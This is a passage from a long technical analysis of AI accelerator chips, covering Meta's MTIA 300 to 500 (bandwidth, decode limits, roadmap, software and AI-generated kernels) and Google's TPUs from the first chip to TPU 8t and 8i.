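The ten active interfaces can carry 1,000 GB/s per chip, so 940 GB/s is close to the maximum. The eight scale-up interfaces alone could not carry that much, so a job within one rack evidently uses the other two as well.

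AllGather reached 838 GB/s, although each chip has only 200 GB/s of bandwidth to other racks, because HCCL avoids sending the same data into a rack sixteen times. With eight racks of 16 chips, each chip can fetch 7 pieces of data from other racks and get the other 120 from its neighbours, which have fetched different ones. Receiving 120 pieces over the 800 GB/s links takes longer than receiving 7 over the slower ones, so the faster links limit the overall speed. If the two kinds of transfer overlap perfectly, the maximum is about 850 GB/s, slightly above the measured figure.

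This method doesn't work for AllToAll, which takes more communication time than any other operation in training recommendation models. Each piece of data in an AllToAll has only one recipient, so neighbouring chips have nothing to share. With 32 chips in two racks, about half the data has to cross between racks, which limits each chip to roughly 400 GB/s. With 128 chips, the limit falls to about 230 GB/s. Meta's chip therefore performs best within a single rack. Adding the two spare interfaces to the links between racks would help larger jobs.

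The test that combined arithmetic with communication supports the case for separate message engines. The chips multiplied large matrices while running 100 collectives in a row, and lost very little speed. Meta says that GPUs can lose over 20% under these conditions, but doesn't name the GPU or describe a test. Bland and colleagues suggest that MTIA 300 lost a little speed because its network interfaces and processing elements share the HBM.

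The 3.9-fold speed-up on the production model applies only to communication. Meta doesn't say what share of the training time communication took on GPUs, but if it was 30%, and none of it overlapped with arithmetic, the whole job would have run about 1.3 times as fast.

Bland and colleagues attribute MTIA 300's advantage in the H100 comparison to its larger scale-up domain and 2.2 times higher bandwidth within it. The two training jobs they profiled, on 40 and 256 chips, used mostly medium and large messages, so the weaker results with small messages matter less there. But the H100 dates from 2022, and Nvidia has since introduced systems that connect 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s each, while MTIA 300 connects 16 chips. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the chip compares with current Nvidia hardware.

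Meta also claims less for MTIA 300 overall than it did for MTIA 200. ServeTheHome summarises the claim as parity with GPUs at a competitive total cost of ownership, although some parts of training ran over 1.8 times as fast.

Bland and colleagues also tested MTIA 300 on the small, frequent exchanges that language models need. When the processing elements sent messages directly, without waiting for the control core to schedule the message engines, an AllReduce within a rack took just under 6 microseconds. That is about four times the delay that Davies and colleagues assumed for Llama 3 70B. With the same 240 rounds per token, the chips would wait about 1.4 milliseconds per token for one another, which would limit a single user to around 700 tokens per second. Bland and colleagues say that most of the remaining delay comes from the network itself, so better software could do little to reduce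 it.

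## Meta's chips for generative AI: MTIA 400, 450 and 500

On 11 March 2026 Meta announced four generations of MTIA. The first, MTIA 300, was already in production for training recommendation models. The other three, MTIA 400, 450 and 500, are the first that Meta developed with generative AI in mind. Meta said these three would be able to handle all its workloads, but that it would use them mainly for generative AI inference in the near future and into 2027. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026), the company wanted more sources of hardware, less dependence on outside chipmakers and lower costs, though it would keep buying other companies' chips.

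### Doubts about MTIA and the cancelled Olympus chip

The announcement followed two months of bad news about the programme. According to Dataconomy, the analyst Jeff Pu said in January that Meta seemed to be scaling back its own chips and turning to AMD. In February Meta signed a very large GPU contract with AMD. The same month, The Information reported that Meta had scrapped Olympus, an advanced training chip, after several development problems, according to Tech Brew (2026). XPU.pub was also sceptical, because the first two MTIA chips had seen little use and Meta kept signing GPU deals. The main contrary sign came from Broadcom, which helps Meta design the chips and had indicated that MTIA production was about to grow.

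Yee Jiun Song, the Meta vice president in charge of its chips, later gave a different reason for dropping Olympus, according to *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, a September 2026 report by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Meta had planned Olympus for 2028 or 2029 and wanted it to handle both training and inference. Song said that cost was one of the main considerations. He argued that if a chip that does both jobs costs about 30% more, that is unacceptable for a company building several gigawatts of capacity. The two explanations are compatible, since a chip that runs into trouble in development usually also becomes more expensive.

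Meta seems to have kept the goal of building a training chip for a time after it dropped Olympus. On 4 March, after The Information's report, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told an investor conference that Meta still planned to develop processors for training future AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). The technical post of 11 March also mentions "future GenAI training". By September, Song was describing a programme focused on inference. None of the four announced chips is mainly for training language models.

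### The four chips

The specifications below are Meta's, as listed in the Tom's Hardware article *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips*. Power is the maximum for one module, and the PFLOPS figures are theoretical peaks.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training recommendation models | General | Generative inference | Generative inference |
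| Power | 800 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 1,700 W |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| PFLOPS, MX4 | not supported | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| PFLOPS, FP8 or MX8 | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| PFLOPS, BF16 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Status in March 2026 | In production | Lab tests finished | Planned for early 2027 | Planned for later in 2027 |

### MTIA 400: more arithmetic and a larger scale-up domain

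MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets, up from one on MTIA 300. Each of the two contains 48 processing elements in an eight-by-six grid, plus a spare row to replace faulty ones, according to ServeTheHome. The chip therefore has 96 working elements, a third more than the 72 on MTIA 300, but it does 8-bit arithmetic five times as fast. Most of the gain must come from the elements themselves, which now have a denser array of multipliers.

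MTIA 400 is also the first of Meta's chips to support 4-bit arithmetic. Besides MX4 and MX8, it supports a training format in which each 16-by-16 block of numbers shares one scaling factor. Training uses each weight matrix both as it is and with its rows and columns swapped. Each square block contains the same numbers after the swap, so the chip doesn't have to compute new scaling factors.

The largest change for language models is in how the chips are connected. MTIA 300s work in groups of 16, whereas a rack of 72 MTIA 400s forms a single scale-up domain. Each MTIA 400 has 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth to the others, compared with 800 GB/s in Meta's MTIA 300 racks. Together the 72 chips have 20.7 TB of HBM and 662 TB/s of memory bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of one-byte weights would take up about 3% of that memory, leaving the rest for KV caches.

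MTIA 400 still supports recommendation models. It has two kinds of cache for embedding tables, one of which keeps frequently used rows in HBM, close to the processor. It also has an instruction that collects 64 scattered numbers in one clock cycle, which suits embedding lookups.

Meta calls MTIA 400 its first chip with raw performance competitive with leading commercial products. The chip's specifications support this, as XPU.pub notes that its memory bandwidth and peak 8-bit and 4-bit speeds were higher than those of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, then the newest on the market. But Meta has backed the claim only with peak figures. Neither Meta's March post nor ServeTheHome's account of Meta's Hot Chips talk in August gives the chip's speed on a language model. By contrast, Meta's engineers published results for nine production models on MTIA 200.

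### MTIA 450: twice the bandwidth

Meta argues that GPU makers build their chips for the most demanding job, pretraining large models, and that customers then use the same chips for inference, often at a higher cost than necessary. Meta designed MTIA 450 primarily for inference. It has twice the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400 and the same 288 GB of memory.

This makes sense for decode, because the chip has to read the weights and all its users' caches for every token. MTIA 400 needs 31 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, and MTIA 450 needs 16. In the earlier worked example, with 70 billion one-byte weights and 8,000 tokens of context per user, either chip has room for 166 users. Each user would get at most 32 tokens per second from MTIA 400 and 64 from MTIA 450. Adding capacity instead would have made room for more users without speeding up service for any of them.

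The faster memory may be hard to buy. MTIA 400 has eight stacks of HBM, each supplying about 1.15 TB/s. If MTIA 450 also has eight, each must supply 2.3 TB/s, 40% more than the HBM4 stack in Ma and Patterson's figures.

Meta also raised the chip's 4-bit arithmetic throughput by 75% to speed up the feed-forward step of mixture-of-experts models. Each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens in a batch, but a large scale-up domain can pool enough users' tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy. Suppose Meta spreads the 128 experts in each layer of a Qwen3 model over 72 chips, and each chip serves 64 users. The chips send 4,608 tokens to the experts in every step. Each token goes to 8 experts, so an expert receives 288 tokens on average. With 4-bit weights, MTIA 400 becomes limited by arithmetic at 326 tokens per expert. Doubling the bandwidth alone would have lowered that threshold to 163,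 and arithmetic would have limited the step in this example. The extra arithmetic raises the threshold to 285, close to the 288 tokens each expert receives. Pooling doesn't help attention, because every user has a separate cache, so the doubled bandwidth matters most there.

MTIA 450 also adds hardware for softmax and FlashAttention. Softmax is the operation in the attention step that turns raw scores into weights adding up to 1. It takes an exponential of every score, which matrix multipliers cannot compute, so it becomes a bottleneck as the multipliers get faster. FlashAttention, a widely used method, calculates attention in small blocks so that the chip never has to write the full table of scores to its main memory. It alternates between multiplication and softmax, so a slow softmax can leave the multipliers idle.

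The chip can also combine different low-precision formats in one calculation without first converting them in software. This suits models that store their weights in 4 bits and their intermediate values in 8. Meta says it has added its own number formats that preserve model quality and take up little space on the chip, but it has not described them in detail.

Song told reporters that this family of chips is Meta's workhorse for general inference and is not meant for services that need extremely fast responses. That fits a design built around HBM rather than SRAM.

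### MTIA 500: more memory, and four smaller compute chiplets

MTIA 500 has 50% more memory bandwidth than MTIA 450 and can do 43% more arithmetic per second at every precision. Meta divided the computing hardware among four smaller chiplets in a two-by-two arrangement. Smaller chiplets are easier to manufacture because a defect ruins less silicon. The four chiplets are surrounded by the HBM stacks, two network chiplets and a chiplet that connects the module to the server's CPU and to the wider network.

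This time Meta did increase the capacity, to between 384 and 512 GB. In the worked example, 384 GB has room for 239 users at up to 72 tokens per second each, and 512 GB has room for 337 users at up to 54. Total output rises from about 17,000 to 18,000 tokens per second, so the last 128 GB would add only 6%. The extra memory would still be useful for long conversations, which may not otherwise fit, and for models with a lot of weights.

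### What the headline figures measure

Meta advertises a 25-fold rise in compute and a 4.5-fold rise in memory bandwidth from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. The compute figure compares MTIA 300's 8-bit speed with MTIA 500's 4-bit speed, as Meta discloses in its post. When both chips run at the same precision, either 8 or 16 bits, the rise is 8.3-fold. Power roughly doubles, so 8-bit compute per watt rises 3.9-fold and bandwidth per watt 2.1-fold. The 25-fold figure is fair only for a model that runs in 8 bits on the old chip and loses no accuracy when Meta moves it to 4 bits on the new one.

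The next table applies the decode and prefill formulas to each chip. The threshold batch is the batch size above which arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, ignoring the KV cache. The last two rows assume 70 billion one-byte weights and 8-bit arithmetic on a single chip.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit PFLOPS per kilowatt | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
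| Memory bandwidth per kilowatt | 7.6 TB/s | 7.7 TB/s | 13.1 TB/s | 16.2 TB/s |
| Threshold batch, 8-bit weights | 98 | 326 | 190 | 181 |
| Threshold batch, 4-bit weights | not supported | 326 | 285 | 272 |
| Decode for one user, tokens per second | 87 | 131 | 263 | 394 |
| Prefill of 2,000 tokens | 233 ms | 47 ms | 40 ms | 28 ms |

Most of the gain in 8-bit throughput came with MTIA 400, which has five times the throughput of its predecessor but only 1.5 times the bandwidth. Meta then prioritized bandwidth, which triples from MTIA 400 to MTIA 500 while 8-bit throughput rises 1.7-fold. MTIA 450 has no more 8-bit throughput per watt than MTIA 400, but it has 71% more bandwidth per watt.

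The threshold batch shows the same shift towards decode. With 8-bit weights, MTIA 400 needs 326 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, while MTIA 450 needs 190 and MTIA 500 needs 181. The later chips therefore waste less of their arithmetic hardware at the batch sizes that memory allows. The shift is much smaller with 4-bit weights, the format Meta seems to expect. The threshold falls only from 326 to 285 and 272, because Meta increased 4-bit arithmetic almost as fast as bandwidth.

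MTIA 300 has a lower threshold than any of them, at 98, because Meta gave it plenty of bandwidth for recommendation models, which do little arithmetic per byte. MTIA 400 is therefore the only one of the four with a high threshold. Meta describes it as a general-purpose competitor to commercial GPUs.

Prefill gains much less from the newer designs than decode does. Moving from MTIA 400 to MTIA 450 doubles decode speed for a single user but shortens 8-bit prefill by only about 14%. Meta's inference software can run the two phases on separate machines, so the company could run prefill on MTIA 400 or GPUs and reserve MTIA 450 for decode.

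### A new chip every six months

Meta says it can release a new chip about every six months, while the rest of the industry takes one to two years. It aims for this pace because AI models change faster than chips do. Engineers design a chip for the workloads they expect, but those workloads may have changed by the time the chip reaches production, often two years later. Smaller, more frequent updates reduce the damage from a wrong guess and let Meta adopt new memory and manufacturing processes sooner.

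Chiplets make this pace possible. Computing, networking and the connection to the server are on separate dies, so Meta can redesign one and reuse the others. It can also make each die with the process that suits it best. MTIA 300, for example, combines a 3 nm compute die with a 5 nm die for input and output. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also use the same chassis, rack and network, so technicians can install a new generation in the space designed for the old one.

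The racks still need more electricity and cooling with each generation. The 72 modules in a full rack draw up to 86 kW with MTIA 400, 101 kW with MTIA 450 and 122 kW with MTIA 500. A data centre that already uses all its power could not replace every chip with one from the next generation. For older buildings without liquid cooling, Meta has a version of the MTIA 400 rack that circulates liquid past the chips and releases the heat into the room's air.

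This fast schedule also leaves Meta little time to learn from one chip before it commits to the next. In mid-September 2026, Song said that the design of MTIA 500 would be finished in about a month. Meta had received its first MTIA 450 samples two weeks earlier, and MTIA 400 was only about to enter production. Anything Meta learns from running MTIA 400 in its data centres will come too late to change the design of MTIA 500, though it could still be applied in software.

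Meta has not kept to this pace for long. MTIA 200 reached its data centres in the first half of 2024, and MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026, almost two years later. Meta plans to deploy three more chips by the end of 2027, about one every seven months. According to Tech Brew, Song told CNBC that it was unusual for any chip company or team to release a chip every six months. XPU.pub compares the plan to Intel's promise of five manufacturing generations in four years, another attempt to catch up after a slow period.

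### The software stack

MTIA chips change every six months. To spare engineers from rewriting their models each time, Meta builds on open-source software that AI engineers already use and keeps the MTIA-specific parts underneath it.

PyTorch is at the top of the software stack and can run a model on MTIA in two ways. In eager mode, the chip carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which makes errors easy to trace. In graph mode, PyTorch records the whole sequence of operations and a compiler then optimises it. The compiler can, for example, merge neighbouring operations so that the chip doesn't have to store the result of one and fetch it again for the next.

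The compiler then needs a kernel for each operation or group of operations. A kernel is a small program that controls how the chip divides the work among its processing elements and when it moves data. PyTorch's compiler automatically generates many kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels, and Meta's tools translate these into instructions for MTIA. Engineers can also write kernels by hand in Triton or C++. For important operations, the software tries several versions of the kernel and keeps the fastest.

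For language models, Meta uses vLLM, an open-source program that manages requests, batches and KV caches. Meta's plug-in for vLLM replaces important operations, such as attention, with kernels for MTIA and leaves the rest unchanged. This gives MTIA features that other developers have written, including continuous batching, in which a new request joins a running batch as soon as another one finishes, and the separation of prefill and decode.

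Meta says that models need no MTIA-specific rewriting and that it runs the same production models on GPUs and MTIA at the same time. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) provides some evidence for this, citing a Bloomberg report that engineers immediately ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on the first MTIA 450 samples. Running a model efficiently is much harder, though; tuning one advertising model for MTIA 200 took eight months. The newer chips should be easier to work with in one respect, because they have fast HBM and performance no longer collapses when data doesn't fit in SRAM.

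### Kernels written by AI

PyTorch has many hundreds of basic operations, most with several variants for different number formats and data shapes. A new chip needs kernels for every operation its users' models contain. Nvidia's programmers and customers have written theirs over many years, while Meta has fewer people to write them and a new chip to support every six months.

Language models can write kernels, but they learned to program mostly from public code. That code includes a lot written for Nvidia's GPUs and almost none for MTIA, which only Meta uses. Meta built two systems, TritorX and KernelEvolve, to work around this gap.

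TritorX aims to cover as many operations as possible. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), Meta's paper on the system, describes how it uses openly available language models to write kernels in Triton. A checking program looks for code that MTIA doesn't support, then the system compiles the kernel and runs it against PyTorch's tests. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and generates a new version. With this feedback, the model can adapt its code to the chip's peculiarities without having been trained on MTIA code.

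TritorX produced kernels for 481 operations that passed all of their tests, more than 20,000 in total. It also works with simulations of chips that don't exist yet, so Meta can have most of a kernel library ready when the first samples arrive. The tests check whether the kernels give correct results, not how fast they run, so TritorX gets a model running but leaves most of the tuning to be done.

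*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name that treats kernel tuning as a search. It generates several versions of a kernel, measures them on the hardware, and develops the promising ones further. To make up for the missing public code, it looks up relevant documentation about the chip and adds it to the language model's prompt. Meta uses the system for recommendation models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs as well as on MTIA.

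KernelEvolve solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public collection of kernel-writing tasks. It also wrote correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. Meta says it cuts development time from weeks to hours. That could weaken one of the strongest reasons to stay with Nvidia, its large stock of finished software. But KernelEvolve also improves kernels for GPUs, so it narrows Nvidia's lead only to the extent that MTIA's kernels had more room for improvement.

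### Iris, and whether production has begun

Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which run inference for posts and advertisements in its apps, and it uses MTIA 300 to train recommendation models. As of December 2026, almost all the public information about its three chips for generative AI, MTIA 400, 450 and 500, describes plans or tests.

On 9 July, Reuters reported on an internal memo about a chip code-named Iris. According to the summary of the memo in trend.at's *Meta startet Produktion von neuem KI-Chip im September* (2026), production would start in September, and six weeks of testing had revealed no major problems. Meta declined to comment, according to Stanciuc's *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (2026).

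Iris is almost certainly MTIA 400. *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips*, an article on a small AI news site, says so, and stronger sources support it indirectly. The first samples of MTIA 450, code name Arke, arrived only in September, and MTIA 500, code name Astrid, was still in design then. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* calls the September chip the fourth iteration, which is right for MTIA 400 if the count starts with MTIA 100. The six weeks of testing in the memo fit less well, because Meta had said in March that its lab tests of MTIA 400 were finished. The memo refers either to those tests or to a later round.

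By early December, public reports had not confirmed that production of Iris had begun. Meta's engineers described MTIA 400's design and peak performance at Hot Chips in August, but ServeTheHome's account of the presentation does not mention any deployment. According to a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, relayed by Wccftech, Meta originally wanted to mass-produce Iris by the end of 2025, with Olympus to follow, and later added Arke to the plan. If that report is accurate, Iris had slipped by about nine months.

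### Arke and Astrid

Meta received 12 Arke chips from the manufacturer TSMC on 1 September 2026. Abdullahi reports that they performed within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations, which is a good result for a first sample. Song said that the tests had revealed no obvious design flaws, but that several months of debugging and optimisation remained while TSMC increased its output. Meta plans to put Arke into its data centres in the first half of 2027, a slightly looser target than the "early 2027" it announced in March.

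Astrid should follow at the end of 2027, in larger numbers than Arke. Song said that Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was shipping at the time. That claim is based on a dozen samples of Arke and on simulations of Astrid. Both chips will compete with whatever Nvidia sells in 2027.

### The agreement with Broadcom

In April 2026 Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership on MTIA through 2029, with an initial commitment of more than one gigawatt of chips. According to 杨, Song said in September that Meta planned to deploy more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the following 12 months. Song expected growth to speed up after that unless the AI market or demand collapsed.

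A gigawatt would be far more than Meta has deployed so far. An MTIA 200 draws at most 85 watts, so even 500,000 of them would use no more than 43 megawatts. One gigawatt would power about 830,000 MTIA 400 modules or 710,000 MTIA 450 modules if nothing else used electricity, and considerably fewer once CPUs, network equipment and cooling are included. The July memo set a target of 14 gigawatts of total computing capacity in 2027, as reported in TechNews' *Meta 自研 AI 晶片 9 月量產，台積電代工降低對輝達依賴* (2026), so one gigawatt would be only about 7% of Meta's planned capacity.

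The agreement also ties Meta to Broadcom for longer than its purchase of Rivos might have suggested. Meta bought the chip start-up for more than $2.5 billion, which gave it the ability to manage the manufacturing and testing of its chips without a partner such as Broadcom. SemiAnalysis calls this poor value, estimating that Meta could have built a team that could do this from scratch for perhaps $100 million a year or more. It reports that Meta wanted only the engineers who worked on accelerators and GPUs, but had to buy the whole company and then cut many of the other jobs. Wccftech named the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek as another possible partner for Arke, but the September reports name Broadcom.

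After Astrid, Meta plans to focus on speed and on the number of tasks its chips can handle at once, and it may use optical fibre to improve performance. In its report on the Hot Chips talk, ServeTheHome also mentions scale-up domains of more than 72 chips in connection with MTIA 500. If Meta builds these, it will have to change at least part of the network that MTIA 400, 450 and 500 were supposed to share.

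## Google's Tensor Processing Units

Google put its first AI chip into its data centres in 2015, about nine years before Meta deployed MTIA 200. It calls its chips Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and uses them for training and inference, including for its Gemini models. It also rents TPUs to cloud customers and, more recently, has let customers install them in their own data centres.

### The first TPU

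*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006 but decided against it because the few programs that could use it ran virtually free on spare capacity. They changed their minds in 2013 after a projection that, if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition with neural networks would require Google to double its data centres.

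Google started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and bought GPUs for training. The engineers designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. To save time, they put it on a card that plugged into existing servers, and they left out many power-saving features.

Most of the chip's arithmetic happens in a grid of 65,536 small multipliers, 256 on each side, called a systolic array. Each multiplier first loads one weight and keeps it. Input numbers then enter from the left and move one place to the right each clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum arriving from above, and passes the new sum to the multiplier below. Finished sums come out at the bottom.

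The chip therefore reads each input from its SRAM once and uses it 256 times, and does not have to store the unfinished sums there. This saves power, because reading a large SRAM takes much more energy than multiplying. At 700 million clock cycles per second, the array performs 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers.

### The results of the 2017 paper

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU that Google used in the same data centres. The figures below are for single dies. The rows on batch size and requests are for one heavily used neural network, whose developers wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds.

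| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 2.6 trillion (8-bit) | 2.8 trillion (floating-point) | 92 trillion (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Batch size at about 7 ms | 16 | 16 | 200 |
| Requests per second at about 7 ms | 5,482 | 13,461 | 225,000 |
| Speed across six networks, weighted by use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

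The time limit greatly reduced the GPU's throughput. With a batch of 64, the GPU could have handled 36,465 requests per second, but answers would have taken 8.3 milliseconds, which was over the limit. The TPU could finish a batch of 200 within the limit.

The TPU's advantage over the GPU ranged from 60 times the speed on one network to none on another. Memory bandwidth was the main reason the TPU fell short of its peak, and it limited four of the six networks. By the threshold formula for decode, the TPU needed a batch of 1,350 to keep its multipliers busy. At a batch of 200, it could reach at most 15% of its peak, or 13.6 trillion operations per second, and Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion. In a simulation, giving the TPU the K80's type of memory roughly tripled its speed, while a larger multiplier array made it slightly slower.

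Excluding the host server's power, the TPU did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt as the CPU and GPU. With the host included, a TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU server. Google kept its prices secret and used power as a stand-in for total cost of ownership. Power is only a loose substitute for cost, since Meta's MTIA 200 was much cheaper than GPUs for the same work but used about as much electricity.

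Google also did not test the TPU against the fastest possible GPU setup. It excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips because they lacked the error correction it required, and it ran the K80 below its top clock speed to fit more cards into a server. Even so, the TPU's lead was far larger than any that Meta reported for its chips a decade later.

### The turn to training

The first TPU could not replace GPUs for training, because training needed floating-point arithmetic and the chip used integers. The second generation, in 2017, was the first that could train models, according to a history on Google's developer site. Google then connected its TPUs in large groups called pods, whose chips exchange data over their own links. TechBriefly's *Google details Ironwood TPU for large scale inference* (2025) describes the generations before Ironwood as focused on training.

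Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, was partly a return to Google's original purpose for the chips, which was inference. insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025) calls it the first TPU designed specifically for inference, but the 2015 chip was also designed for that. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) more precisely calls it the first designed explicitly for large-scale inference. The models that Google measured in 2017 had 5 to 100 million weights and could each run on one chip, whereas many of the language models that Ironwood runs need several.

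### Ironwood

Google announced Ironwood in April 2025. Each chip has two compute dies, which software treats as separate devices. The chip has 192 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 7.37 TB/s and performs 4.6 PFLOPS in FP8, which is close to the figures for the chip in the earlier worked example. Running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, a single Ironwood could generate at most 105 tokens per second for one user. With 93 users, each with 8,000 tokens of context, it could generate about 38 per second for each user.

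Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure work, said Ironwood would bring customers into "the age of inference". Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* reports that he meant a period in which what a trained model can do with data matters more than the model itself. Google also had in mind AI agents that look things up and produce results without waiting for a person to ask each question. Such agents generate far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

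Ironwood is less specialised than the slogan implies. It has six times the memory capacity and five times the peak arithmetic of Trillium, the previous generation, so the balance shifted only slightly towards memory. Its threshold batch with 8-bit weights is 313, close to the 326 of Meta's general-purpose MTIA 400. Gupta and Krishnan (2025) write in *From silicon to softmax* that Google also uses Ironwood for "massive-scale training".

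Ironwood's most unusual feature is how many chips can work together. Google offers it in pods of 256 or 9,216 chips, and each pod is a single scale-up domain. The larger pod has 1.77 petabytes of HBM and draws nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. The smaller pod has 49 TB of HBM, enough to store the 671 GB of DeepSeek-V3 about 70 times. Few models would need the larger pod for inference, so its size probably matters most for training.

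Ironwood's scale-up domain of 9,216 TPUs differs from Meta's 72-chip rack in how the chips are connected as well as in size. The chips form a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connects directly to six neighbours and the ends of every row join to make a ring. Optical switches link blocks of 64 chips, so Google can divide a pod into smaller grids or route around faulty parts. A message to a distant chip must pass through the chips in between. If all 9,216 formed a grid of 16 by 24 by 24, the farthest pair would be 32 hops apart.

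SemiAnalysis has tested Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its *AI inference glossary* gives a cost of 18.1 cents per million tokens on Ironwood, 22.2 on Nvidia's B200 and 27.6 on the B300, with 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 of output and 100 tokens per second for each user. All three chips ran in FP8 because Ironwood has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips have that hardware, so they could do better than this comparison suggests for customers willing to use 4 bits.

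### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

On 22 April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation, which has two chips: TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Google had never split a generation this way before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. In Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat explains that the company foresaw rising demand for inference several years earlier and decided that specialised chips would be more efficient. Each chip can still handle both training and inference.

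The specifications of the new chips come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) and from Vahdat. Ironwood's SRAM figure follows from Google's statement that TPU 8i has three times as much.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Both | Pretraining | Inference and reinforcement learning |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
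| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak PFLOPS | 4.6 (FP8) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 10.1 (4-bit) |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 1.2 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |
| Network | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |

TPU 8t has more arithmetic throughput and less memory bandwidth than TPU 8i, as expected for a training chip. With 4-bit weights, TPU 8t needs a batch size of about 480 to keep its arithmetic units busy. TPU 8i needs about 290, close to the 285 and 272 for Meta's MTIA 450 and 500.

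Google claims that TPU 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models that must answer quickly. TPU 8i has only 17% more memory bandwidth, so bandwidth cannot explain most of that gain. Most of it probably comes from changes that shorten the time chips spend waiting for one another, which in a large group can exceed the time they spend reading weights from memory.

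One change is the Collectives Acceleration Engine, a unit that combines partial results from different cores. Google says it cuts the on-chip delay of these operations by up to a factor of five. It replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores, which specialise in scattered memory reads such as embedding lookups. TPU 8t keeps its SparseCores because Google also wants to use it to train models with large embedding tables.

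The network has also changed. A torus suits the training of conventional models, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token may have to be sent to an expert on any chip in the pod, and the farthest chips in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 are 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops apart. The new network, Boardfly, puts four chips on a board, connects eight boards directly to one another to make a group, and joins up to 36 groups through optical switches. Messages travel at most seven hops. Google says this reduces delays by up to 50% for communication-heavy work. The drawback is a smaller pod, with 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

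Google also tripled TPU 8i's SRAM to keep more of the KV cache on the chip. Vahdat writes that this keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip", which can be true only for some workloads. With one-byte numbers, the 384 MB of SRAM holds the cache for about 2,300 tokens of Llama 3 70B. Even 1,024 chips together would hold the caches for only 300 conversations of 8,000 tokens, with no room for anything else. A provider with many users would still have to keep most of their caches in HBM.

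Google advertises nearly three times as much computing power for a TPU 8t pod as for an Ironwood pod, 121 exaFLOPS against 42.5 (an exaFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). The TPU 8t figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the Ironwood figure is for 8-bit, the same kind of comparison as Meta's 25-fold claim. Gupta and Mugazambi say 4-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's throughput. At 8 bits, a TPU 8t pod would therefore reach about 60 exaFLOPS, 1.4 times Ironwood's figure.

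The 8-bit speed of TPU 8i is less clear. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaFLOPS in FP8 for a pod, or 10.1 PFLOPS per chip, the same as Google's 4-bit figure. If both figures are right, TPU 8i is no faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit, and it is faster than TPU 8t in 8-bit.

Training a large model also takes more than one pod. Google's new Virgo network can connect over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Google says its software can spread one training job over more than a million chips. At that scale, some part is nearly always failing. Google aims for the chips to spend over 97% of their time on useful training, and its systems detect faulty links and route around them without stopping the job. Google claims that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, and that both chips deliver up to twice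 Ironwood's performance per watt.

### TPU 8tx, TPU 8i Max and availability

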